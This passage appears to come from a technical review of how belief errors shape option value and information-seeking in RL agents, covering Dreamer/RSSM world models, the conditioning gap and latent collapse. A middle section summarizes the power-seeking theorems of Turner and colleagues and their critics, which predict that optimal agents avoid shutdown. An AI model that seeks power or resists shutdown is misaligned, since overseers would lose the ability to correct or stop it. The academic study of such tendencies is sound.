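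The warranted probability is 0.7 for every agent in the table. News arrives after one step in the first three rows and never arrives in the last.

| Agent | Belief in good state | Estimated value, commit / wait | Action | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.63 | waits | 0.63 |
| Overconfident | 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.87 | commits | 0.10 |
| Expects to learn nothing | 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.09 | commits | 0.10 |
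| Expects news that never comes | 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.63 | keeps waiting | 0 |

The overconfident agent loses 0.53 by committing. As in the tiger problem, the loss occurs only past a threshold. An agent commits once its belief in the good state exceeds about 0.95, so raising that belief from 0.70 to 0.95 changes nothing, but raising it slightly further causes the full loss.

The agent that expects to learn nothing loses just as much, even though its belief about the state is exactly right. A Dreamer agent whose latent prior never produces the news could end up in this position, like the one that learns to skip the sign in the maze. Under latent collapse, though, the agent really would learn nothing by waiting, so committing is the better choice. Correcting its forecast alone would make it wait for news it cannot use.

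That would put it in the last row, where each step of waiting looks worthwhile, as it does to a QMDP planner, because the next step should reveal the state. Waiting by mistake is not always safer than committing by mistake. The loss in this example is at most 0.10 only because the project was barely worth starting. With a warranted probability of 0.95, committing is worth 0.85 and waiting for real news is worth slightly more, so an agent that waits forever for news that never comes gives up 0.85.

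When the agent chooses how much to commit, instead of all or nothing, the prospect of learning does not always favor caution either. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized but fails for decision-makers who are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### When news arrives gradually

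Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, analyze a firm deciding when to pay a fixed cost for a project with fluctuating profits. Their average growth rate is either high or low, and the firm has to infer which from the profits themselves. It does best to invest once profits exceed a threshold, which falls as the firm becomes more confident of high growth. The firm in the paper always has the correct belief, but the rule implies that a firm that overestimates the chance of high growth will tend to invest too early, and one that underestimates it too late.

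Even a firm that is certain of the growth rate does not invest as soon as the project would break even. For example, a project might cost 100, with a discount rate of 5% a year, volatility of 20% and growth of either 3% or zero. Under the formula for known growth, a firm certain of 3% waits until profits reach 7.7 a year and a firm certain of zero waits until they reach 9.3, although the project breaks even at 2 and 5 respectively. Both firms wait because profits might still fall, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A firm wrongly certain of 3% would invest at 7.7 instead of 9.3, which is too early but still well above the break-even point of 5. The example with two states exaggerates the effect of false certainty because the hidden state is the only thing left to learn there.

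Gierens and Neumann also find that waiting becomes more attractive when a firm can learn the growth rate faster from its profits. A firm that underestimates how much it will learn from its observations would therefore invest too early, for the same reason as the agent in the third row of the table. In their simulations, knowing the growth rate from the start was worth less than a tenth of the cost of the investment. A firm with a wrong belief can lose more than that, and if it starts out completely certain of that belief, updating by Bayes' rule will never correct the error.

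### Why most goals favor more options

In the examples so far, the agent has a known goal and keeps options open because it may learn something. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) asks whether an observer who does not know an agent's goal can still predict that the agent will keep options open.

In their small example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. In the left room it can settle in one state or alternate between two. In the right room it can settle in either of two states or alternate between them. The right room therefore contains a copy of the left one. Relabeling the states turns every course of action available on the left into one available on the right.

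The proof uses this symmetry. If a reward function makes going left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes going right the best choice. Every reward function that favors left thus has a partner that favors right. So among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favor right as left, which is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem.

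Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average return that an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible goals, leaving out the reward for the state itself:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function and $V^*_R$ is the best achievable return under it. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

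The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend on the state, and an environment with the required symmetry. The agent observes the state and follows an optimal policy, so it makes no mistakes about how the environment works. The results on avoiding shutdown also assume the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are partially observable and learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize.

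*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the theorem by raising the minimum share of reward assignments that favor avoiding shutdown in the same small environment from half to three-quarters. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the theorem by considering only goals that fit an agent's training rewards. It concludes that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, if it has learned a goal at all.

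Even an agent with perfect knowledge can do better by choosing the action that leads to less power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but when rewards are random, the second action is optimal twice as often.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting reassigned rewards reveals little about any particular agent, which pursues its own rewards, not rearranged versions of them. He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep forever. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. One could reply that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, but then it is unclear why the number of states should predict behavior in the original problem.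 The objection doesn't challenge the mathematics, but it weakens the theorem as a forecast of what trained agents will do.

### What survives a wrong belief

The theorem does not directly extend to agents that cannot see the state. Planning over beliefs instead of states does not fix the proof. There are infinitely many beliefs, and their rewards all depend on the rewards of the same hidden states, so one cannot freely swap rewards between beliefs.

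Two philosophers use more general frameworks that suit this case better. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires that acts on its own probabilities. In one example, the agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes, the agent takes the first only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, so the probability that it does is 10%. If it wrongly believes only one later prize remains, the probability rises to 50%. If it wrongly believes there are a hundred prizes, the probability falls to 1%, and it may pass up a good prize for one that does not exist. The agent still tends to keep options open despite the error, but these are the options it believes it has.

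Turner and colleagues describe a related case in which the agent does not know all of its actions. One branch leads to two final states that it knows how to reach. The other leads to three, but it has discovered only one of them. The first branch gives this agent more usable power, although the second would give more to an agent that knew every action.

When state is hidden, an agent may not know which of its options to use. Suppose one of ten sealed boxes contains a prize and the agent may open only one. If it cannot tell the boxes apart, having all ten is no better than having one chosen at random, since either gives it a 10% chance. If it can look inside them before choosing, having all ten guarantees the prize. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. On that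 measure, seeing inside the boxes increases the agent's power without adding any boxes, and Tarsney counts information among the sources of power. An agent that is falsely certain the prize is in the third box would expect to lose nothing by giving up the other nine.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first choice, and an agent that only wants to reach one outcome prefers the second. So an observer who sees an agent turn down what looks like the more flexible position cannot infer that the agent's belief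 is wrong.

### Fewer options or hastier acts

Belief errors can be read as discouraging an agent from acquiring options, because it will not spend effort on an option whose potential value it does not see. They can also be read as a cause of hasty, irreversible acts, in which the agent gives up options it would have needed.

The project example shows how the two are related. Suppose that the agent must decide now whether to commit or walk away with 0, but can pay for the right to wait. The most it should pay is

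$$\max(0.9p,\; 3p-2) - \max(0,\; 3p-2)$$

This price is zero when the agent is certain of the bad state, rises to 0.60 at $p = 2/3$, and falls back to zero at about $p = 0.95$. A calibrated agent with $p = 0.7$ would pay up to 0.53. An agent that wrongly believes $p = 0.97$ would pay nothing, and would commit immediately even if it already had the right to wait. An agent that is wrongly certain of the bad state would not buy the option either, but it would abandon the project instead of committing to it.

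False certainty tends to make an agent do less when keeping options open takes effort, such as collecting a key that might be useful later, and more when options stay open unless the agent acts. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the available options. A robot that is falsely certain its path is clear doesn't have this reason to avoid the vase.

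Errors can also make an agent less or more likely to resist shutdown. An agent that does not recognize an off switch has no reason to protect itself from it. One that wrongly believes someone is about to press the switch may take drastic steps that a better-informed agent would consider unnecessary.

The hasty act is usually the more serious of these failures because the agent can't undo it. An agent that declined to collect a key can often go back for it once its belief improves, but it cannot restore the broken vase. But keeping options open does not always mean being cautious. Gallow considers a game in which a player can either make a safe choice that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if they survive, face the same choice again. Most of the possible plans in that game begin with roulette. An agent that overestimated its chance of surviving would have even more reason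 to take the risk.

Gierens and Neumann, Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow all reason about ideal agents, so their results do not show how often a learned belief about hidden state leads to either failure. An experiment would have to vary the agent's belief about the state separately from its expectation of new information, because an error in either can make the agent commit too early. It would also need reversible and irreversible actions with the same immediate reward, to distinguish a loss of option value from a general tendency to act sooner.

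## Analysis of training: why learned filters misstate their uncertainty

An RSSM learns from stored images, actions and rewards, which do not include the hidden state. Training therefore cannot check the agent's belief directly. It improves the model's account of the stored images, and any calibration has to come as a by-product. Leaving out rewards, training minimizes a sum over each stored sequence, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out:

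$$\sum_t \Big( -\log p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big] \Big)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing each image from the memory and the latent sample. The second is the KL divergence of the latent posterior from the latent prior, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The sum is an upper bound on the negative log probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence, a quantity that takes too much computation to calculate exactly. The difference between the two is a KL divergence between the filter's beliefs and those the model implies given the entire sequence. Training shrinks this difference, so it pulls the belief at each step towards one that also uses later observations. But a filter that guides an acting agent has only the observations up to the current step.

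### The conditioning gap

Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, work out what this does to the belief. Let $C$ be everything observed so far and $F$ the observations still to come. With hindsight the posterior would be $p(z \mid C,F)$. The filter sees only $C$, so it has to give the same answer for every future that could follow. Averaged over those futures, training minimizes

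$$\mathbb{E}_{F\mid C}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid C,F)\big] = \int q(z)\log q(z)\,dz \;-\; \int q(z)\;\mathbb{E}_{F\mid C}\big[\log p(z\mid C,F)\big]\,dz$$

The future enters only through the average logarithm in the last integral. Turning that average back into a probability distribution gives

$$\omega(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{F\mid C}\big[\log p(z\mid C,F)\big]\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity that training minimizes is then $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\omega] - \log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the best possible $q$ is $\omega$, the geometric average of the posteriors that hindsight would give. The correct belief is their ordinary average, $\mathbb{E}_{F\mid C}[p(z\mid C,F)]$. In an ordinary average, a state stays possible if any future would support it. In a geometric average, a single future that makes a state nearly impossible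 is enough to rule it out.

For example, suppose that later evidence will place $z$ at either −1 or +1, with equal probability and a variance of 0.01 in each case. The correct belief has two narrow peaks and an overall variance of 1.01. The geometric average has a single peak at 0 with a variance of 0.01, because the squared distances $(z+1)^2$ and $(z-1)^2$ average to $z^2+1$. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so both possible values are ten standard deviations away. Training still favors the geometric average because its average divergence from the hindsight posteriors is 50 nats, compared with 99.3 for the correct belief and 100 for a belief concentrated on one of the two peaks.

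A larger network or a more flexible distribution would not help, because the correct belief loses even when the filter can represent it. Bayer and colleagues call the remaining divergence the conditioning gap. In their own minimal example, a filter that sees nothing at all should have a variance of 1, and its trained belief has the variance of a fully informed one, 0.1. (They describe it as narrower still, but that would hold only for an ordinary product of the posteriors. In a geometric average the exponents add up to one.)

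The latent variables in recent Dreamer agents are categorical. They take one of several separate values, with no midpoint between them, so the formula gives a different error. Suppose a reward is on the left or the right, and later evidence will point left with probability 0.7 and leave an observer 99% sure of whichever side it points to. The correct belief in "left" is 0.70, but the geometric average gives odds of $99^{0.7-0.3} \approx 6.3$, or a belief of 0.86. If the later evidence would leave the observer 99.9% sure, the trained belief rises to 0.94. The formula leaves an even split unchanged but exaggerates any lean toward one side, much as an agent does when it overreacts to evidence in the tiger problem. The exaggeration is greatest when a later observation would settle the question, which is also when looking is most valuable.

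The gap vanishes only if later observations add no information about the present state beyond what the filter already has. Bayer and colleagues say this is nearly true when the current observation reveals the state or when each state follows with certainty from the one before. They suspect that both cases are overrepresented in common test environments, many of which simulate robots with deterministic physics. That would explain why several earlier studies found little benefit in giving the filter later observations during training.

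A fact fixed before the agent arrives, such as which side of the maze holds the reward, is still subject to the conditioning gap. The fact never changes, but the agent does not know it at the start, so the whole gap occurs in its first belief. More generally, an agent has a reason to investigate such a fact only if a later observation could add to what it knows. The conditioning gap therefore appears in tasks where information-seeking matters, but may not appear in the benchmarks researchers use to develop filters.

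Bayer and colleagues tested the effect on three datasets. In one, a model read images of handwritten digits row by row, and the top rows could belong to a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0. Letting the filter see the whole image during training improved the bound on the log-likelihood from −98.99 to −88.45. The model trained with a past-only filter generated only 1s and 3s at about the right frequency.

On recorded drone flights, a filter with full hindsight scored 2.41, better than the 2.13 of one that could look ahead only at the start. To compare what the two models had learned about the drone's movement, the researchers replaced both learned filters with the same particle filter. The model trained with full hindsight still made predictions closer to the true final positions. On traffic speeds near Seattle, a past-only filter led to predictions that were too concentrated, but letting the filter look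 at the first seven steps was enough to match full hindsight on the test data. These results show that the gap can damage a model, but not how an agent would act on that model, since none of the three tasks has an agent.

The conditioning gap should reduce information-seeking in an agent that takes the trained belief literally, because it makes the agent too sure, either of the likelier side or of a midpoint that is never the true state. A Dreamer actor may not take the belief literally. If the filter outputs 0 whenever the evidence is inconclusive and −1 or +1 otherwise, the actor can learn that 0 means "unknown" and go to read the sign. Exaggerated confidence in the likelier side is harder to correct, because the actor sees only one sample and would have to recognize the exaggeration from its memory.

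### Surprises that end up in the dynamics

If a belief is sharply concentrated at 0, an observation will soon indicate that the state is +1, and some part of the model has to account for the jump. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that in an RSSM this part is the transition model, which predicts how one state leads to the next.

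The paper gives the example of a person who holds a box and says there is a hamster inside. You believe them, but when the box opens, a cat jumps out. The most likely explanation is that the person lied. But if you could not revise your earlier belief, you would have to conclude that hamsters can turn into cats. An RSSM has the same problem because its posterior for each step uses only the observations up to that step. The KL term then compares the new posterior with a forecast made from the old, unrevised one. The model can reduce the penalty for a surprise only by making the forecast wider, so it overestimates the randomness of the environment (aleatoric uncertainty).

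Becker and Neumann checked this in a system simple enough for exact calculation. Its four-dimensional state oscillates with slight damping, and the variance is 0.01 for the transition noise and 0.025 for the observation noise. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and trained one model on the RSSM's objective and others on a smoothing objective, which lets later observations revise earlier beliefs. The models trained on the smoothing objective recovered the true transition noise. The model trained on the RSSM's objective learned a much larger value, and its estimate of the deterministic part of the dynamics was about ten times further from the truth. Its beliefs were also worse than those of an exact filter that, like the RSSM, used no later observations.

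Smoothing worked equally well with exact formulas and with a neural network, so the fault lies in the objective rather than the network. The test leaves out the RSSM's deterministic memory, which also cannot revise old beliefs but could help the model predict some of the jumps.

In the earlier example, the same training can make the posterior too sharp and the transition model too noisy. The hidden state never moves, so the true transition variance is zero. But if the belief sits at 0 with variance 0.01 and the next observation puts the state at −1 or +1 with the same variance, the Gaussian forecast that best fits the jump has a variance of 1.02. Once the learned dynamics are this noisy, a later observation no longer determines the earlier state, and the pull towards a sharp compromise weakens. Training the posterior and transition model together can therefore reduce one error while increasing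 the other.

The extra noise can make an early look seem less useful than it is. Suppose the fork in the maze is ten steps beyond the sign. If the model wrongly expects the reward to have a 5% chance of switching sides at each step, an imagined agent that has read the sign turns the right way only 67% of the time, and the sign seems to offer about a third of its real benefit. An agent with such a model is likely to skip distant signs and, if it can, look again shortly before it has to decide.

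In an RSSM, however, the width of the forecast can vary with the memory. If the model learns that the jump happens only when the agent reads the sign, imagined rollouts branch at the right moment and the sign keeps its full value. The model wrongly treats the reading as the moment when the reward is placed, but the agent's best course of action is the same. The noise does harm when the model spreads it over steps that reveal nothing.

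### Why the noise may help, and a Kalman-based repair

RSSM agents perform well despite this fault, and Becker and Neumann argue that the inflated transition noise is part of the reason. The model is trained to fit stored data, but the agent is trained to earn reward, and as it improves it reaches situations the data do not cover. If the model is overconfident in those situations, it can mislead the policy. Many other agents guard against this by estimating epistemic uncertainty, for example with an ensemble. In an RSSM, the inflated noise may provide similar protection by accident.

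If so, correcting the noise should make the agent worse unless something replaces it. Becker and Neumann added a recurrent network that runs backwards over each training sequence, so that an RSSM could use later images. Scores fell on all six PlaNet tasks and all eight Dreamer tasks. For example, the PlaNet agent's final score for swinging a ball into a cup fell from 783 to 233 out of 1,000. On average, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the transition network to represent epistemic uncertainty, did not make up the loss.

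This is only indirect evidence that the noise is useful. During training, the extra network passed on information from many future images, but when acting, the agent had only the current image to feed into it. That mismatch alone could have lowered the scores. The researchers conclude that the extra network was a poor design.

They therefore built a new model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). Its encoder turns each image into an estimate of the latent state and a variance for that estimate. A Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule to Gaussian distributions, combines the estimate with the forecast and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. During training, a backward pass revises the earlier beliefs. This pass follows a fixed formula with no learned parameters of its own, so good revised beliefs require good original beliefs, and the agent can act on the original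 ones. The VRKN has no separate deterministic memory, and it uses dropout to model epistemic uncertainty.

The table gives the average final scores of Dreamer agents on the same four tasks: running as a cheetah, walking, swinging up a pole and catching a ball in a cup. The averages are calculated from Becker and Neumann's scores for each task.

| Condition | RSSM | VRKN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 885 | 887 |
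| Floating discs hide parts of the image, noisy actions | 510 | 557 |
| Sliding walls hide parts of the image, noisy actions | 685 | 752 |
| One image every 4 to 8 steps | 397 | 543 |
| One image every 4 to 8 steps, noisy actions | 295 | 497 |
| Same images plus body sensors at every step | 637 | 738 |
| Same images plus body sensors, noisy actions | 487 | 653 |

The two models tie on the standard tasks, where little is uncertain. The VRKN's lead is largest when images are rare and actions are noisy, so the agent must rely on its belief for long stretches. Without dropout, the VRKN's score on the standard pole swing-up task fell from 819 to 442. This fits the view that a model with accurate transition noise needs another safeguard against overconfidence.

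Better beliefs did not always bring much more reward. When discs partly hid the ball, the RSSM often failed to reconstruct its position and the VRKN got it right, but the difference in score was small. When both ball and cup were hidden from the start, the RSSM's reconstructions showed them moving without any visual evidence, while the VRKN's barely changed. These are selected examples, and the study did not measure the calibration of the agents' beliefs. The agents also had no way to get more images, so the scores cannot show whether a repaired filter makes an agent seek more or less information.

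The Kalman pass must process each sequence one step at a time, which makes training slow. *KalMamba* (Becker, Freymuth and Neumann, 2024) removes that limit. It uses Mamba, a fast sequence model, to calculate the dynamics for all steps in advance, then runs the Kalman filter and the backward pass in parallel. On four control tasks with noisy sensors and actions, KalMamba clearly outperformed an RSSM and almost matched the VRKN. On standard image tasks, it was slightly worse than both. With training sequences of 256 steps, the VRKN had completed 650,000 of its million steps when a 24-hour limit ran out, while KalMamba trained about as fast as it did on short sequences and its scores rose slightly.

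KalMamba's actor, however, receives only the mean of the belief, so, like a certainty-equivalent controller, it cannot use the belief's uncertainty to decide whether to gather information. Becker and colleagues leave policies that use this uncertainty to future work.

### Latent collapse

The KL term can also make a filter stop using its observations. It penalizes any difference between the latent posterior and the latent prior, and therefore any new information that an image adds to the latent variable. The penalty is lowest when the posterior equals the prior and the image adds nothing. Training keeps a piece of information only if it improves the reconstructions by more than it increases the penalty.

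A small sign can fail that test. If a sign is equally likely to read "left" or "right", its reading carries one bit, and storing it adds 0.69 nats to the loss. Suppose the decoder's loss is half the squared error in each pixel value, and the two readings differ only in a few pixels that are either 0 or 1. Without the stored reading, the decoder predicts 0.5 for each of these pixels, which adds 0.125 nats per pixel. The readings must therefore differ in at least six pixel values before storing the sign reduces the decoder's loss by more than 0.69 nats, even if the agent's whole reward depends on the sign. Storing the reading also helps the model predict the reward at the fork, but training has to carry that benefit back through every step in between.

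In severe cases the whole latent variable collapses. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange et al., 2023) reports that a plain variational model of a pole balancing on a cart mapped every situation to a single latent state. Preventing this required several additional training measures, which shifted training toward spreading situations across the latent space and away from learning the dynamics.

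DreamerV3 has two main remedies. One is the threshold on the gap between the latent prior and posterior, a method called free bits. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) defines it for each latent dimension, where the loss counts a divergence as

$$\max(\mathrm{KL},\, \lambda)$$

with $\lambda$ as the threshold. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the first version of the DreamerV3 paper, sets the threshold at 1 nat and applies it to the loss as a whole. The sign is then free if it is the only news in its image. If the rest of the image already brings more than 1 nat of news, the sign costs the full amount. Free bits remove a reason to discard information but do not force the latent variable to carry any, or to carry the part that matters for the task.

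The other remedy is KL balancing, which splits the term in two, as *VIGOR* (2026) writes out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dyn}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\big]$$

Here sg marks the distribution that training holds fixed. The dynamics loss, with a weight of 1, moves the prior towards the posterior, and the representation loss, with a weight of 0.1, moves the posterior towards the prior. Without this split, training can reduce the divergence by blurring a well-informed posterior until it matches a poor forecast. *LUMOS* (2025) explains that the weights are uneven because the posterior contains more information, so the prior should move more. In the example of the sign, the penalty on the encoder falls to a tenth, so a difference of one pixel value is enough to justify storing it.

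These settings do not automatically carry over to other designs. *DreamFormer* (2026) doubles the number of categorical variables in the latent state. The divergence is a sum over those variables, so the old weights penalized the posterior more heavily and contributed to collapse. *DreamFormer* fixed this with a schedule of new weights that at first favored the dynamics loss by about ten to one. Reconstructing images also protects against collapse, as *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out, but it uses capacity on details that do not matter for control.

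Free bits can leave the latent prior too uncertain. Suppose the agent's memory makes it 90% likely that the sign will read "left", but the prior still assigns that reading 50%. Either reading then produces a divergence of 0.69 nats. If this is below the free-bits threshold, the threshold applies at every step, and nothing else in the image is new, the dynamics loss is flat and provides no gradient to correct the prior. In imagined rollouts, the sign would seem more informative than it is, and the agent would look at it too often.

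*NashDreamer* (2026) tests for collapse at a single event, in games where chance picks one of $K$ equally likely outcomes. It measures the divergence of the posterior from the prior for each outcome and averages the results. A correct model gives an average of $\log K$. A value near zero indicates collapse, while a value far above $\log K$ means that the prior gives too little probability to what happens. Such a test can reveal the loss of one decisive sign, which an average over all images would hide, but the tester has to know where the decisive events are.

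Latent collapse should usually lead a Dreamer agent to look less, because its imagined rollouts show no benefit from observations that don't affect the latent variable. A planner with a separate, accurate model of its sensors could keep looking even though it cannot use what it observes.

### Simple distributions and single samples

Even with a sound objective, a filter can only represent beliefs that its distribution can express. The latent variable in an RSSM has either a Gaussian distribution with independent dimensions or a set of independent categorical distributions. A Gaussian has only one peak, so if the true state is either −1 or +1, it can either cover both values and give the highest probability to the impossible values between them, or cover only one. In an illustration by Bayer and colleagues, the best Gaussian covers both peaks of a two-peaked distribution or only one, depending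 on how wide the peaks are.

An agent whose belief covers both sides is still uncertain, so it has a reason to seek information. If it has no chance to do so, it may steer for the midpoint. That reason disappears when the belief settles on one side, because the agent is then falsely certain.

A categorical variable can give high probability to several values, but separate variables cannot represent how facts depend on each other. Suppose there are two equally likely cases: the key is in the red box and the exit is on the left, or the key is in the blue box and the exit is on the right. If one latent variable represents the key and another the exit, the model can do no better than giving each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, including the two impossible ones. Opening the red box would reveal where the exit is, but the agent undervalues looking because its belief implies that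 the box's contents are unrelated to the exit. A single variable with a value for each combination avoids this problem, but only the training loss determines which arrangement the model learns.

An RSSM passes a single sample of its latent state to its memory, which can also turn uncertainty into false certainty. If the latent variable represents which side the reward is on, the next forecast starts from the sampled side as if it were known. The VRKN avoids this by carrying the mean and variance forward, but its belief can have only one peak, and its actor still receives a sample. Only measurements on trained agents can show whether an RSSM's memory retains the uncertainty that the sample loses.

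### Learning the belief update itself

The Wasserstein Belief Updater of Avalos and colleagues addresses several of these causes. It alternates between training three parts. The first is a model of the environment with its own latent states, transitions, rewards and observations. The second is a network that updates the belief over those latent states. The third is the policy, which receives numbers describing the whole belief instead of one sample from it. The belief can have several peaks because it comes from a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one.

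The training target differs from an RSSM's. It is the next belief that Bayes' rule gives in the learned model, given the current belief, an action and an observation. Computing this belief in full would require a sum over every latent state, so the researchers use samples to estimate how far the network's answer is from it, and train the network to reduce that distance. The target contains no future observations. If the network matches it exactly, its belief is correct under the learned model and there is no conditioning gap, though errors in the model itself remain.

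Avalos and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that the returns predicted by the latent model are close to the real ones, on average, if the training losses are small. The other is that histories with similar beliefs have similar expected returns, so the policy does not lose distinctions that it needs. In the first guarantee, the part of the permitted error that comes from the belief update works out at

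$$\frac{R_{\max}\,L_{\tau}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in the model, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L_\tau$ is the average Wasserstein distance between the learned and the exact update. That distance is the least cost of moving probability around to turn one distribution into the other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.01 already permits an error of $100\,R_{\max}$, as large as the highest possible return. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the learned update is almost exact. In practice the researchers minimize a KL divergence, which is easier to compute, and the guarantees then hold only as it approaches zero.

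The guarantees also depend on where the agent goes. The first averages over the histories that the agent's own policy produces, and the second gives a looser bound for rarer histories. An agent that never walks to the sign could have small losses and still predict poorly what it would believe after reading it. This is a serious limit for information-seeking, which requires accurate forecasts of observations the agent is not yet making.

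Another condition is access to the true state during training. A simulator can provide it, and extra sensors might in a laboratory, but an agent that learns only from its own camera does not have it. Researchers who have the true state can also check a belief against it directly, which they cannot do with stored images alone.

The tests compared the Wasserstein Belief Updater with a recurrent agent that had no world model and with DVRL, an earlier method that tracks its belief with a particle filter. In a card game in which the agent had to name the suit shown eight steps before, only the Wasserstein Belief Updater learned to remember. It also scored highest in a version of Space Invaders that hid the direction of the aliens. The recurrent agent learned faster when balancing a pole without seeing its speed, but the new method eventually caught up. With noisy observations, the new method learned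 good policies sooner, and the recurrent agent eventually reached comparable scores.

Those comparisons do not separate the benefit of a better belief from that of training with the true states, and they do not include a Dreamer agent. Avalos and colleagues expect the method to need a lot of computation with camera images. A belief closer to the exact one should bring the agent's estimate of the value of looking closer to the actual value, so the agent could look more or less often, depending on the error being corrected. That prediction remains untested for this method because the agent did not have to give anything up for an observation in any of these tasks.

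## Measurement: learned beliefs compared with the true state

In a small enough problem, researchers can compute the exact belief and compare it with a trained network's memory. The memory is a long list of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need a measure that works however the network encodes information. Lambrechts and colleagues used mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another.

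### Information shared with the exact belief

To estimate the mutual information, they trained a second network $T$ to score pairs of a memory $h$ and an exact belief $b$. Some pairs came from the same moment, and others were shuffled. Whatever scores $T$ gives,

$$I(h;b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[T(h,b)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(h,b)}\big]$$

Training makes the right-hand side as large as possible, which gives an estimate that, apart from sampling error, cannot exceed the true value.

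In one test, the T-Maze, the agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction. With a corridor of length 50, an agent on the best route visits 102 states equally often, so a perfect memory would share $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits with the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

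Most of those bits concern the agent's position. A network that always encoded the agent's position but no longer encoded the treasure's location would share $\log_2 51 = 5.67$ bits. This exceeds the 5-bit minimum, but the agent would still have to guess at the junction.

In the other test, Mountain Hike, the agent senses only its altitude, with some noise, and has to find its way to the summit. In a harder version, it also does not know which way it is facing. The exact belief takes too much computation here, so a particle filter with a correct model of the terrain approximated it with a cloud of possible positions. The link between shared information and return held across five types of recurrent network in every environment:

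| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These correlations include networks at different stages of training. Training tends to raise both the shared information and the return, so some correlation would appear even if neither affected the other.

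Mutual information also cannot detect miscalibration. If a memory stored 0.95 whenever the exact belief was 0.7, and 0.99 whenever it was 0.8, an agent that took the stored numbers literally would be overconfident. Mutual information would not fall, because each stored number would still identify the exact belief. In the T-Maze without random moves, the exact belief is never uncertain, so that test measures memory and not how a network represents uncertainty.

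Lambrechts and colleagues also tested the networks on histories with more random actions than usual. The shared information still rose during training but was lower when actions were more random. This matters for information-seeking because an agent that takes an unusual detour to look at something creates an unusual history, and it has to rely on its memory of that history.

A decoder can also recover the exact belief quite accurately from an untrained recurrent network, as Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. The network's random connections give each history its own pattern of activity, which a powerful decoder can translate into a belief. The researchers therefore tested translation in both directions, from the learned state to the exact belief and from the exact belief back to the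 learned state. A network that merely stores its whole history fails the second test, because many histories lead to the same belief.

Kuo and colleagues compared two agents with nearly the same architecture. One learned its memory from rewards alone. The other learned it by predicting the next observation and reward, and its policy received the mean and variance of the resulting latent distribution. The prediction-trained agent's states were closer to the exact beliefs in every type of task. But both agents came close to the best possible return in most tasks, so a memory can differ substantially from the exact belief without noticeably reducing the return.

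The difference mattered in the hardest version of the tiger problem, in which listening was accurate only 70% of the time and the tiger had a 10% chance of changing doors at each step. Only the prediction-trained agent approached the best return. It also adapted better when agents trained at 70% listening accuracy faced 80%, scoring −15.9 compared with −25.6.

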